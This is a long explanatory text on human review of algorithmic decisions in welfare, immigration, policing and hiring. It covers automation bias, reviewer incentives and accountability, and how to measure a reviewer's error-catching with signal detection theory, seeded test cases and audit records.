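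These employers volunteered, and the exercise was not an audit, so the findings don't show how common the problem is. The ICO also studied processes and not outcomes, so nobody knows how many of the red candidates would have been good at the job. But the findings do undermine the value of asking organisations whether they check AI outputs, because these employers would presumably have said that they did. The ICO's draft impact assessment cites a government survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. The survey covered every use of AI, including many that don't involve decisions about people.

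### What it costs to disagree

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool recommends which case or action officials should consider next. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about it through freedom of information requests, and Robert Booth reported on them in the *Guardian* in November 2024, when about 41,000 people were facing removal action. Officials had to write an explanation if they rejected a recommendation about returning somebody to another country, but not if they accepted it.

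The documents show that officials had to do more work to reject a recommendation than to accept it. Privacy International alleged that this would encourage them to rubber-stamp the recommendations. The Home Office replied that the tool follows rules and that a caseworker reviews every recommendation on its individual merits. The documents do not show how many recommendations officials would have rejected if the work had been equal.

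A written reason helps an appeals officer or a court, and asking for one may discourage the careless overrides that made the bail judges' decisions worse. The harm comes from asking reviewers to explain only their overrides. Managers can create the same imbalance without a form by questioning each override and ignoring confirmations.

A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the caseworker has run out of time and has to choose, and she thinks there is a probability p that the refusal in front of her is wrong. Her manager rereads grants and would notice 90% of the mistaken ones. A mistaken refusal comes to light only if the applicant appeals, which 40% of wrongly refused applicants did in the earlier example. If she gets the same blame for either mistake, granting the benefit is the safer choice for her only when

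0.4p > 0.9(1 − p)

which means that p has to exceed about 69%. But if the office regards a wrong refusal as 2.7 times as bad as a wrong grant, it should want her to grant the benefit whenever p is above 27%. A caseworker who thinks the chances are even would therefore protect herself by confirming the refusal, and serve the office's own stated aims by overturning it. She needn't be lazy or biased to confirm.

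If the manager checked confirmations and overrides equally thoroughly, the reviewer's threshold would fall to 50%. To bring it down to 27%, the office would also have to treat a wrong refusal as the more serious mistake when appraising her work.

### Clerks who could overrule the computer and rarely did

Polish job centres used a profiling system from 2014 to 2019. According to GISWatch, an annual review of rights online, front-line staff interviewed each unemployed person at a computer, the system scored every entry from 0 to 8, and the total put the person into one of three profiles. The profile determined what help they could apply for. According to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, 2% were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, which had the least access to help.

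The clerk could change the profile, but the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that clerks did so in 0.58% of cases. Panoptykon attributed the low rate to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective. At that rate, the benefits office's caseworkers would override about six of their 1,000 refusals.

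A low override rate alone proves little, since nobody knows how many of the Polish profiles were wrong. But AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports an official evaluation in which 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change. Staff who thought profiling was useless but still followed it more than 99 times in 100 probably did so for some reason other than being convinced by it. The comparison is rough, because job centres answered the evaluation as organisations and the override figure comes from the system's early days.

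The interview also limited what a clerk could contribute. HIIG notes that the question about the main obstacle to returning to work sounded open but had 22 preset answers, so a clerk could not record any other obstacle. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO warned that reviewers tend to fall back on the system's output when they have no information of their own.

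The ministry refused requests for the scoring rules, classing the algorithm as "not public information" until an administrative court ruled otherwise in 2016, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The criteria had never been part of the law, and *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* adds that nobody discussed them while the law was going through parliament. In 2018 the Constitutional Court held that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the tool used, and the government then abandoned the tool. The ruling was about who may set the rules, so no court established that clerks were rubber-stamping.

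### Authority in only one direction

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to assess whether a woman who has reported a violent partner is likely to be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns one of five levels of risk, from negligible to extreme. The level determines what protection the woman gets. The officer may raise it but not lower it.

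Limiting authority in this way can be reasonable, because the woman may die if an officer wrongly lowers the level, while wrongly raising it wastes some police time. The benefits office could adopt a milder version in which one caseworker can grant a benefit, but two must confirm a refusal if the applicant faces eviction.

But being allowed to raise the level doesn't mean that officers will. The audit organisation Eticas, which worked without access to the system, reported in 2022 that officers kept the calculated level in 95% of cases. Satariano and Toll Pifarré of the *New York Times* gave the same figure in *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (2024), and reported that at least 247 women had been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. In an official review of 98 of the killings, 55 of the women had received a negligible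 or low score.

Critics allege that officers rely too heavily on the scores. Spain's interior ministry replied that officers are trained to overrule the scores when the evidence calls for it, and it credits the system with a large fall in repeat attacks. The 55 low scores are established, but they can't settle the argument. Most women whom the police assess receive one of the two lowest levels, so some killings would fall in that group even if the scores were as accurate as possible. Judging the officers requires knowing whether they had evidence that pointed to a higher level, and neither figure shows that.

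### Whose interests the reviewer serves

A reviewer with enough time and nothing to fear from her manager may still leave an error in place if correcting it doesn't suit her employer. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran an unusually large experiment on whether professionals correct discriminatory advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

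The researchers first had 528 members of the public play applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "generic" kind used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" kind left out gender and nationality. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, with advice from one of the models or with no advice. The researchers told those who had the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

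The warning made no detectable difference, since participants were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. They didn't follow either very closely, choosing an applicant the model graded clearly higher only about 55% of the time. The advice still changed the results. Without it, participants' choices slightly favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model it turned into discrimination against women. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not remove bias over nationality. Participants' own preferences counted for about as much with AI as without it, so the human and machine biases added up and the reviewers did not filter out the machine's.

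Participants in the hiring version of the experiment earned more if the applicant they chose got more sums right, and those in the lending version earned more if the applicant repaid more. Nobody earned anything for being fair, and most would have earned more by following either model than they did by choosing for themselves. Many real lenders and recruiters work under similar incentives, so the design is realistic, but it can't show what the same people would have done if fairness had counted towards their pay.

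*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) includes follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, which suggest that many participants would have wanted permission before overriding the AI. The interviewees generally saw it as their role to represent their employer's point of view, and they did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. One said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on how their decisions had turned out. Thirteen volunteers can't show how widespread these attitudes are, and the finding about employers' priorities comes from the interviews, not the experiment.

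An employer's priorities may also differ from the interests of the people it makes decisions about. The ICO's impact assessment notes that when automated decisions go wrong, the harm often falls on individuals and not on the organisation. In the benefits office's accounts, a wrong grant appears as an overpayment, while a wrong refusal appears as a saving unless the applicant appeals. The office may say that a wrong refusal is 2.7 times as bad as a wrong grant, but its budget implies a ratio well below one. A caseworker who is guided by her manager's worries about the budget will apply the lower ratio without being told to.

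### Who takes the blame

Suppose a caseworker who has three minutes and twenty seconds to review a case confirms a wrong refusal, and the family loses its home. An inquiry into who approved the decision finds her name on it.

A reviewer who takes the blame for a system's decisions despite having limited control over them is in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) takes the term from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Investigators and the press dwelt on the operators' mistakes, but a light on the control panel had indicated that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

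Sterz and colleagues would say that a person without real control isn't responsible, but Elish points out that she may be blamed anyway. Besides being unfair to her, this has practical consequences. If the inquiry ends with her dismissal, her successor inherits the same workload and model, and the people who set the workload learn that a reviewer's signature protects them. Caseworkers who expect to be blamed may also start choosing whichever answer is easiest to defend, which is usually the system's recommendation rather than their own judgment.

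### Whether a named reviewer is more than a label

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) go further in *Humanwashing*, a term modelled on greenwashing, and accuse organisations of involving humans for show. A developer or public body says there is a "human in the loop", which suggests safety, but nobody specifies what the person sees, when she can intervene or whether her intervention has any effect. They point out that a real control loop sends instructions back to the machine it monitors, as when an operator steers a remote robot. A benefits decision has no such return path, so the phrase doesn't describe how the caseworker and the model interact.

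Wilson and colleagues also see a legal incentive to claim human involvement without being explicit about it. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would not have covered systems in which a human played a part, and in their view the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions leave the same gap. They quote the American scholar Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that human oversight policies allow agencies "to shirk accountability for any harms that result".

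The paper is an argument and contains no new data on how often this happens. A less cynical explanation is also possible, because the ICO's employers seem to have believed that their managers were deciding. Wilson and colleagues' test is still useful. They ask what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence there is of it, and they treat a reviewer with no evident effect as a probable case of humanwashing. That is fair if the organisation claims that she prevents errors, but less fair if she is there to hear an applicant out, which may be worth doing even when it leaves the decision unchanged.

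The opposing case is that a named person will take more care over a decision they expect to answer for. The best-known evidence is *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), in which students carried out a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes missed problems or gave wrong instructions. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions were less likely to miss problems that the aid had failed to flag, and less likely to follow the aid when other instruments contradicted it.

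The result is old and concerns students and cockpit displays, and it was less clear with professional pilots. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling pilots they would be held accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely to feel accountable. The elected bail judges followed the algorithm more closely as a vote approached, which is another reason to doubt that outside pressure always improves judgment.

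Elish and Skitka can both be right, because they describe people in different positions. The students in Skitka's study had more reliable instruments to check and the power to act on what they saw, so accountability gave them a reason to use that power. A person in a moral crumple zone has no such power, and making her accountable only decides in advance who will be blamed. What people must account for also matters. The students improved when they had to answer for accuracy or for the whole task, whereas a caseworker with a target of 18 files an hour has to answer for speed.

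Making a named reviewer responsible is therefore worthwhile if the reviewer answers only for what they control. In the benefits office, the manager has to answer for whether the caseworker had ten minutes for each file.

### Terms for the reviewer's job

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, among other principles for designing the reviewer's role, that reviewers measured on throughput should not suffer in their careers for overriding the system, and that their training should include cases where its output is known to be wrong. An office can turn such principles into terms that a caseworker could show to her manager or her union. Most of the terms below rest on the cases and calculations above. Only the one on accountability has experimental support, and that support is mixed.

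- The caseworker's task is to find out whether a proposed refusal is wrong. The office tells her in writing that it regards a wrong refusal as 2.7 times as bad as a wrong grant, and that saving money is not a reason to confirm one.
- She can grant, refuse or hold a case without asking anyone first, and her decision takes effect before any letter goes out. A manager who reverses it records the reason and signs it.
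- She sees the whole file, can look up official records that the model did not use, and can telephone the applicant or the employer.
- Her workload allows an average of ten minutes a file, and more where the files are selected because they are uncertain. If applications rise, a named manager must add staff, send her fewer files or accept a backlog. The manager may not shorten the time.
- She has no target for files closed or for agreement with the model. Her appraisal counts a 28-minute enquiry as 28 minutes of work, whatever she decides at the end of it.
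- She gives a reason of the same length for confirming a refusal as for overturning it.
- Her manager rereads the same proportion of her confirmations as of her overrides, and tells her which of both kinds turned out to be mistaken. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) similarly recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.
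- She answers for reading the file and for giving her honest reasons. A named senior manager answers for the choice of model, its error rate and the staffing. If the office has broken the term on workload, it may not discipline her for an error that she would have needed the missing time to find.

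## Measuring whether review catches errors

A caseworker who has ten minutes, the whole file and no reason to fear overriding the model may still miss most of the wrong refusals, and her office would not know. The software automatically counts how often she overrides the model, but that count does not measure how well she reviews.

### Why the override rate cannot settle it

Caseworkers with the same override rate can leave very different numbers of errors. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 refusals are wrong, and three caseworkers each override 105 refusals, a rate of 10.5%. The first has a 60% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, so 60 overrides are right and 45 are wrong, which reduces the errors from 100 to 85. The second picks 105 refusals at random. About 10 of those overrides are right and about 95 are wrong, so the errors rise to about 184. The third catches all 100 wrong refusals and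 wrongly overturns five others, leaving five errors.

With e for the share of refusals that are wrong, H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the override rate is

eH + (1 − e)F

Even an office that knew e exactly could not work out both H and F from this one number. Setting a target for overrides would not help either, because the caseworker who overrides at random would meet it without opening a file.

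Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, compare how much people rely on a system with how much they should, and warn that the gap can grow unnoticed while the system seems to work well. The comparison has to be made case by case, because totals can hide the difference between careful and random review. The model should be followed on 900 refusals, and the careful caseworker and the random one each follow it on 895, so judging by the totals, both appear to rely on it almost exactly as much as they should.

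### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory separates two things that the override rate combines: how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones (her sensitivity) and how much evidence she needs before she objects (her threshold).

Signal detection theory assumes that each file gives the caseworker some amount of evidence that the refusal is wrong. Wrong refusals usually give more of it than correct ones, but a correct refusal can look suspicious because of an odd payment that turns out to be regular income, and a wrong one can look ordinary. If the office could plot the evidence, it would see two overlapping bell curves, one for correct refusals and one, further to the right, for wrong refusals. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. The caseworker objects whenever the evidence passes a certain point, and the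 threshold, written c, is the position of that point relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means she is reluctant to object.

The usual estimates, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to language models deciding when to act, need only the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(5%) is −1.64. The careful caseworker therefore has a sensitivity of 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.9, and a threshold of about 0.7. The random caseworker objects to 10.5% of wrong refusals and the same share of correct ones, so her sensitivity is zero.

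A caseworker can change her threshold without getting better at reading files. The table shows what happens to the 1,000 refusals if her sensitivity stays at 1.9. The last column counts a wrong refusal as 2.7 times as bad as a wrong grant, the ratio the office gave its caseworkers in writing.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong refusals left | Wrong grants created | Total errors | Weighted errors |
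|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (objects readily) | 83% | 17% | 17 | 154 | 171 | 200 |
| 0.7 | 60% | 5% | 40 | 45 | 85 | 153 |
| 1.2 (objects reluctantly) | 40% | 1.6% | 60 | 14 | 74 | 176 |

The reluctant caseworker makes the fewest errors, but the middle one does the least harm by the office's own standard. The reluctant caseworker reads payslips as well as the others do, so she needs a different instruction or a manager who complains less about overpayments. If the office knew only that she missed 60 wrong refusals, it might send her on a course about payslips instead.

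In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed using this theory to study human oversight. They argue that features of the task, the system and the person can affect sensitivity, the threshold or both. In the benefits office, showing the payslip beside the proposal should raise sensitivity, while requiring a form only for overrides probably raises the threshold.

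They also extend the theory to unfair outputs, where somebody must first choose a standard of fairness. Suppose the model refuses seasonal workers more often than other people with the same yearly income, because it assesses income one month at a time. A caseworker who confirms such a refusal has missed an error only if the office regards this treatment as unfair. Until the office decides, it can't calculate her hit rate for unfairness.

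*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach to explain results from ten datasets in which people received AI advice on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. In all ten, people with advice did worse than an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge separately and a second person settles any disagreement, but not always for the same reason. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%, so people with advice could have matched the alternative just by accepting more of it. At classifying book reviews as positive or negative, people already accepted about as much advice as they rejected, and they could have matched the alternative only by getting much better at telling good advice from bad.

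Measuring sensitivity and threshold separately also helps show whether training has improved people's judgment or only made them give one answer more often. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) describes a course that showed analysts 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones. Their sensitivity rose by 0.36 with no significant change in their threshold, which indicates that they had not simply learned to answer "AI" more often. An office that trains caseworkers on refusals known to be wrong should check whether they have simply become more likely to call any refusal wrong.

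The formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide, which a single pair of rates can't confirm. They also fail when a reviewer catches everything or nothing, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. A common correction adds half a catch and one case, so 20 catches out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction and reports "not sure" answers separately instead of counting them as right or wrong. Separate reporting would suit the caseworker's "Cannot tell yet" button too.

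### Seeded cases

To calculate a hit rate, the office needs refusals it knows are wrong. Airports have the same problem measuring how often screeners detect weapons, so many project X-ray images of weapons onto the images of passengers' bags. The screener presses a button if she suspects something, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was a test. If it was, she examines the bag again without the projected image, so that the test doesn't cause her to miss a real weapon.

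*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners' scores predicted whether they would detect real prohibited items that auditors tried to smuggle past them. This matters because a test can be precise and still measure the wrong skill. An earlier study had found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

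Projected threats don't always look real. Screeners in one study considered about a third of the images unrealistic. In *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found visible flaws in one image in six, but the flaws had only a small effect on detection.

The benefits office can make a seeded case from an old file by changing the names and introducing an error, such as counting a back payment as salary. This works for errors visible in the documents. But a caseworker may find no tax records for the applicant, or try to telephone an employer who doesn't exist. Seeded cases therefore test how well she checks documents, which a better model might take over, and largely leave out what she learns from a telephone call. The office could add some old cases with their original records and a note of what the employer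 said, and show her the note only if she asks for it.

The choice of errors also affects the result. If every seeded case contains a back payment, caseworkers will learn to look for back payments and the hit rate will rise sharply. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend a large library of threats that represents what screeners have to find. Refusals overturned on appeal are a convenient source of errors for the office, but they over-represent mistakes that an applicant could spot.

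Seeding can also change the behaviour it measures. People are more likely to miss rare things, and one purpose of the airport system is to make threats less rare. If the office's model improved until only 30 refusals in 1,000 were wrong, adding 40 seeded errors would more than double the number that caseworkers encounter. This might benefit applicants by making caseworkers more alert, but the hit rate could fall again if the tests stopped.

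The projected images record only hits and misses. The office can measure a caseworker's false alarms by checking her 105 overrides. If 45 of them turn out to be wrong, her false-alarm rate is between 4.8% and 5.4%, however many wrong refusals she missed, because the number of correct refusals can't differ much from 900. Finding her misses takes more work, because they are scattered among 895 confirmations.

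### How many seeded cases the office needs

For a margin of error m at 95% confidence, the number of seeded errors is

n = 1.96² × H(1 − H) / m²

With a hit rate of about 60% and a margin of ten percentage points, n is 93 cases. If caseworkers catch 56 of the 93, their hit rate is probably between 50% and 70%. A margin of five points would require 369 cases.

Unlike the override rate alone, the result lets the office estimate how many people it still wrongly refuses after review. If caseworkers made 60 correct overrides in a month and catch 60% of errors, there were about 100 errors and they missed about 40. If they catch 70%, they missed about 26, and if they catch 50%, they missed about 60. The estimate assumes that seeded errors are about as hard to catch as real ones.

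The main burden of seeding errors is the time it takes. A file with an error takes about 28 minutes to deal with properly, so 93 of them take up to 43 hours. If four caseworkers share the 1,000 refusals equally, measuring each of them to within ten points would take about 174 hours, more than the office spends on review in a month. Collecting the results would also be slow. Airports typically project threats onto 1% to 4% of bags. At 4%, each caseworker would see ten seeded errors a month and need more than nine months to reach 93.

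If the office pools the results of all four caseworkers, it needs only 43 hours and about ten weeks. Pooling is the right way to test whether the screen, the workload and the instructions let caseworkers catch errors, because all four share those conditions. But it can hide large differences between people. Three caseworkers who catch 75% of errors and one who catches 15% also average 60%. With 23 cases each, the margin of error for an individual is about 20 percentage points, which is small enough to notice the fourth caseworker but too large to rank the other three.

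Judging individuals requires more seeded errors. Psychologists call a test reliable if repeating it would rank people in a similar order, and they measure reliability on a scale from 0 to 1. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected threats gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that the threats were hard enough for screeners to miss at least one in ten. That is acceptable for a first impression. If the result has consequences for a person, such as compulsory retraining, they cite advice to reach at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. The standard formula for lengthening a test, which fitted their data, gives about 170 threats for 0.8 and 390 for 0.9. At ten seeded errors a month, the benefits office would need almost a year and a half to reach 170, and the caseworker may have changed by then.

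### Blind second review

The office can use real errors instead of invented ones by asking a second caseworker to decide a sample of real cases without seeing the model's proposal or the first caseworker's decision. This covers every kind of error that occurs in practice, including those that only a telephone call would reveal. But errors are scarce in a random sample. To include 93 of them, the second caseworker would have to read about 930 files, which would take 155 hours.

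The second caseworker also makes mistakes, and even a few can distort the result. Suppose she recognises 70 of the 100 wrong refusals but also thinks 45 of the 900 correct ones are wrong. The office would then count 115 errors. If the two caseworkers make their mistakes independently, the first caseworker will have overturned only about 44 of those 115, so her hit rate would appear to be 38% when it is really 60%.

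If two reviewers make the same mistakes, comparing their decisions will make review look more accurate than it is. Suppose both learned the rules from the same manager and misunderstand the rule on back payments. Neither will notice refusals that are wrong under that rule, and the office will take their agreement as proof that the refusals were right.

People can also make the same mistakes as a model, because the cases that mislead it are often hard for people. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, when the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer agreed with the first only 47% of the time. An office that treated the second opinion as the truth would have counted more than half of those good overrides as false alarms.

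When the two caseworkers disagree, someone senior should establish the answer, with time to obtain records that neither of them used. That person should also check some of the cases where they agree. Berger and colleagues' results suggest that second opinions may still be valuable for making decisions. Their alternative arrangement was on average 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice, and it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

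A second review can also make the first reviewer less careful. Gaube and colleagues used a hiring process with two official overseers to test a template for documenting oversight, and found a risk that each overseer would leave responsibility to the other. If the benefits office doesn't reveal which files it will reread, the first caseworker has less reason to rely on a colleague.

### Outcomes, logs and reasons

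Later events sometimes show who was right. The office can check whether people it granted the benefit to were really eligible, but it hears about a wrong refusal only if the applicant appeals. Suppose caseworkers correct 60 of 100 wrong refusals, and 16 of the other 40 applicants appeal successfully. The office then knows of 76 errors, of which its caseworkers caught 60, and concludes that their hit rate is 79% instead of 60%. If fewer people appeal, it overestimates the hit rate even more.

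The office can at least reopen a refused application and find out what the applicant's income was. A bank has the same difficulty as the bail researchers, because it can't find out whether somebody would have repaid a loan she never received. It could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, if it were willing to bear the losses.

Logs of time and files opened are easy to collect and cover every case, but they can show only that a review was inadequate. A caseworker who confirmed a refusal after two seconds didn't weigh it, but a file left open for ten minutes may or may not have been read carefully. On the office's old screen, the log recorded whether caseworkers had opened the payslips. The redesigned screen displays the payslips automatically, so the log no longer includes this information. Once caseworkers know that the office monitors their time, they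 may also keep files open for longer without reading more.

Written reasons show more about what a reviewer considered. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that people justify high-stakes decisions in their own words. "Income above limit" only repeats what the model proposed, whereas "April total includes £300 back pay, confirmed by employer" makes a claim somebody can check against the file. But people can write a good reason for a decision they made without thinking, and a language model can write one for them. Reasons are most useful for finding out why a caseworker missed a seeded error. If she wrote that she had checked for back payments and found none, the problem is sensitivity, but if she wrote that the payment was too small to justify an override, the problem is her threshold.

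### Why the results must be split by group

Suppose half of the office's applicants were born abroad, and the model makes the same number of errors in each half. The careful caseworker's results might look like this:

| | Born in the country | Born abroad | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals corrected | 38 of 50 (76%) | 22 of 50 (44%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Correct refusals overturned | 36 of 450 (8%) | 9 of 450 (2%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
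| Sensitivity | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Threshold | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

She recognises errors almost equally well in both groups, but needs much more evidence before she grants the benefit to somebody born abroad. As a result, 28 people born abroad remain wrongly refused, compared with 12 in the other group. The column for everyone does not show this difference.

Gaube and colleagues cite Ben Green and Yiling Chen as evidence that human oversight can introduce bias. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked members of the public to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm. The score also led them to make higher predictions for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. Checking the algorithm alone for bias would not have revealed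 this disparity, because it arose from how people used the score.

Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) examines a Kentucky law that made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges were more likely to override this default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Part of the gap arose because judges in whiter counties followed the new default more often than judges in racially mixed counties did. An office should therefore compare override rates between groups within each reviewer's caseload as well as overall.

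The evidence on selective adherence among officials is mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In one, 904 participants followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. The last experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, which the researchers suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the benefits office can't assume that its caseworkers are biased, or that a good result will last.

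Override rates are as ambiguous when compared between groups as they are overall. If the model made 70 of its 100 errors on applicants born abroad, an even-handed caseworker would override about 64 refusals in that group and 42 in the other, so equal numbers of overrides would be a sign that something was wrong.

Seeded cases can avoid this problem. The office can prepare two versions of the same file that differ only in the applicant's name and place of birth, and give them to different caseworkers. The error is equally hard to spot in both, and because the applicants are fictional, nobody has to collect sensitive data about real ones. But the office needs about 93 seeded errors for each group to measure each hit rate to within ten percentage points, and the margin of error on the difference is still about 14 points.

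### Fairness to staff and claimants

Small samples can make a good caseworker look bad. If all four caseworkers catch 60% of errors in the long run and each receives 20 seeded cases, there is a 42% chance that at least one will catch fewer than half. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results, and the EU requires extra training for those who fall below a set level. The benefits office shouldn't discipline anybody based on a few months' tests. If a caseworker does poorly, it could reasonably give her more seeded cases or ask whether hers were unusually difficult.

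Caseworkers should know that some cases are seeded, as the airport screeners did, but not which ones. They should learn the answer as soon as they have decided, and be able to challenge it. If the person who prepared the case misread the rules, the office could mark a correct decision as a mistake.

The office must never create a test by changing the proposal on a live application. If caseworkers miss 40% of errors, 93 such tests would lead them to refuse about 37 people who qualify. Blocking the refusal letters would prevent most of the harm, but the applicants would still wait longer, and one failure to block a letter could leave a family without money. Using a fictional applicant avoids the danger altogether. If the office adapts an old file, it should remove everything that could identify the applicant, who provided those details to apply for a benefit and not for staff training.

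In the 43 hours that caseworkers spend on 93 seeded errors in fictional cases, they could review about 260 real files, so the office should add staff time for testing instead of taking it from applicants. In a blind second review, the second caseworker may telephone an employer who has already answered the same questions, and the employer may start to wonder about the employee. If any of these checks shows that a real person was wrongly refused, the office should correct the decision at once.

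### A record that an auditor could check

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with tests of how well people perform. A checklist might include whether reviewers know about their tendency to trust AI too much. An office could tick that box after a single presentation without learning whether anyone caught more errors. Testing gives better evidence, but it is expensive and the results may not apply elsewhere. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, and warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, particularly if organisations can justify it afterwards. The office should therefore set and date its targets before it sees the results.

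The invented record below covers three months and 3,000 proposed refusals. In it, the review meets the break-even condition, so it does more good than harm overall, but it misses one of its two targets.

| Item | Result, January to March | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and targets | Catch wrong refusals. Hit rate of at least 55%; no more than 10 points between groups. A wrong refusal counts as 2.7 wrong grants. | Signed document dated 15 December |
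| Seeded errors | 72 of 120 caught: 60%, probably between 51% and 69% | The 120 files, their answers and any challenges from staff |
| Overrides | 315, of which 180 were right and 135 wrong | A sample of the overrides, with the evidence for each answer |
| False-alarm rate | 135 of about 2,700 correct refusals: 5% | The calculation |
| Sensitivity and threshold | 1.9 and 0.7 | The calculation |
| Wrong refusals missed | About 120, probably between 80 and 170 | The calculation, and whether seeded errors resemble real ones |
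| Results by group | Seeded errors caught: 46 of 60 for applicants born in the country, 26 of 60 for those born abroad. **Target missed.** | Matched files that differ only in name and place of birth |
| Blind second review | 100 confirmed refusals reread; 5 were wrong | How the office chose the 100 files; letters correcting the 5 decisions |
| Time | Average of 10 minutes a file; 54 confirmations took under 30 seconds | Software logs; results of rereading the 54 files |
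| Limits | Seeded cases did not test errors that only a telephone call would reveal. Results for individual caseworkers are too uncertain to rank them. | Number of seeded cases for each caseworker |
| Action | Second caseworker to check every confirmed refusal of an applicant born abroad until a new test meets the target | Name of the responsible manager, staff hours added and date of the new test |

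## Keeping review effective over the years

The benefits office's caseworkers caught 60% of the seeded errors between January and March. They may catch far fewer in three years, even if the screen, the job terms and the written instructions stay the same. Review becomes less effective for several reasons, which need different remedies. Most of these problems show some sign before many applicants have been harmed.

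### Errors become rare

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites the experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that established it, in which participants missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of searches and 30% when they appeared in 1%. Later studies found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners too.

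*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible reasons why people often miss targets that rarely appear. They may stop searching sooner, demand more evidence before calling something a target, or pay less attention to the features that would lead them to it. A caseworker who rarely sees a wrong refusal might close the file earlier, dismiss an odd payment as normal, or stop looking at the lines where back payments appear.

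Reviewers may be most likely to miss errors that lack a clear description. *How did I miss that?* reports an experiment in which 12 people searched for particular objects and for anything belonging to certain categories. When the category targets were rarer, participants missed 37.5% of those but only 5% of the particular objects. A caseworker who knows about back payments may therefore keep finding them while missing more of the errors that nobody has described to her.

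These experiments used pictures that people search in seconds, so they do not predict how far a caseworker's hit rate would fall. Suppose a better model cut wrong refusals from 100 a month to 30, and caseworkers' hit rate fell from 60% to 40%. They would then miss 18 wrong refusals a month instead of 40. Fewer applicants would be harmed, but each person the model wrongly refused would be less likely to have the mistake caught.

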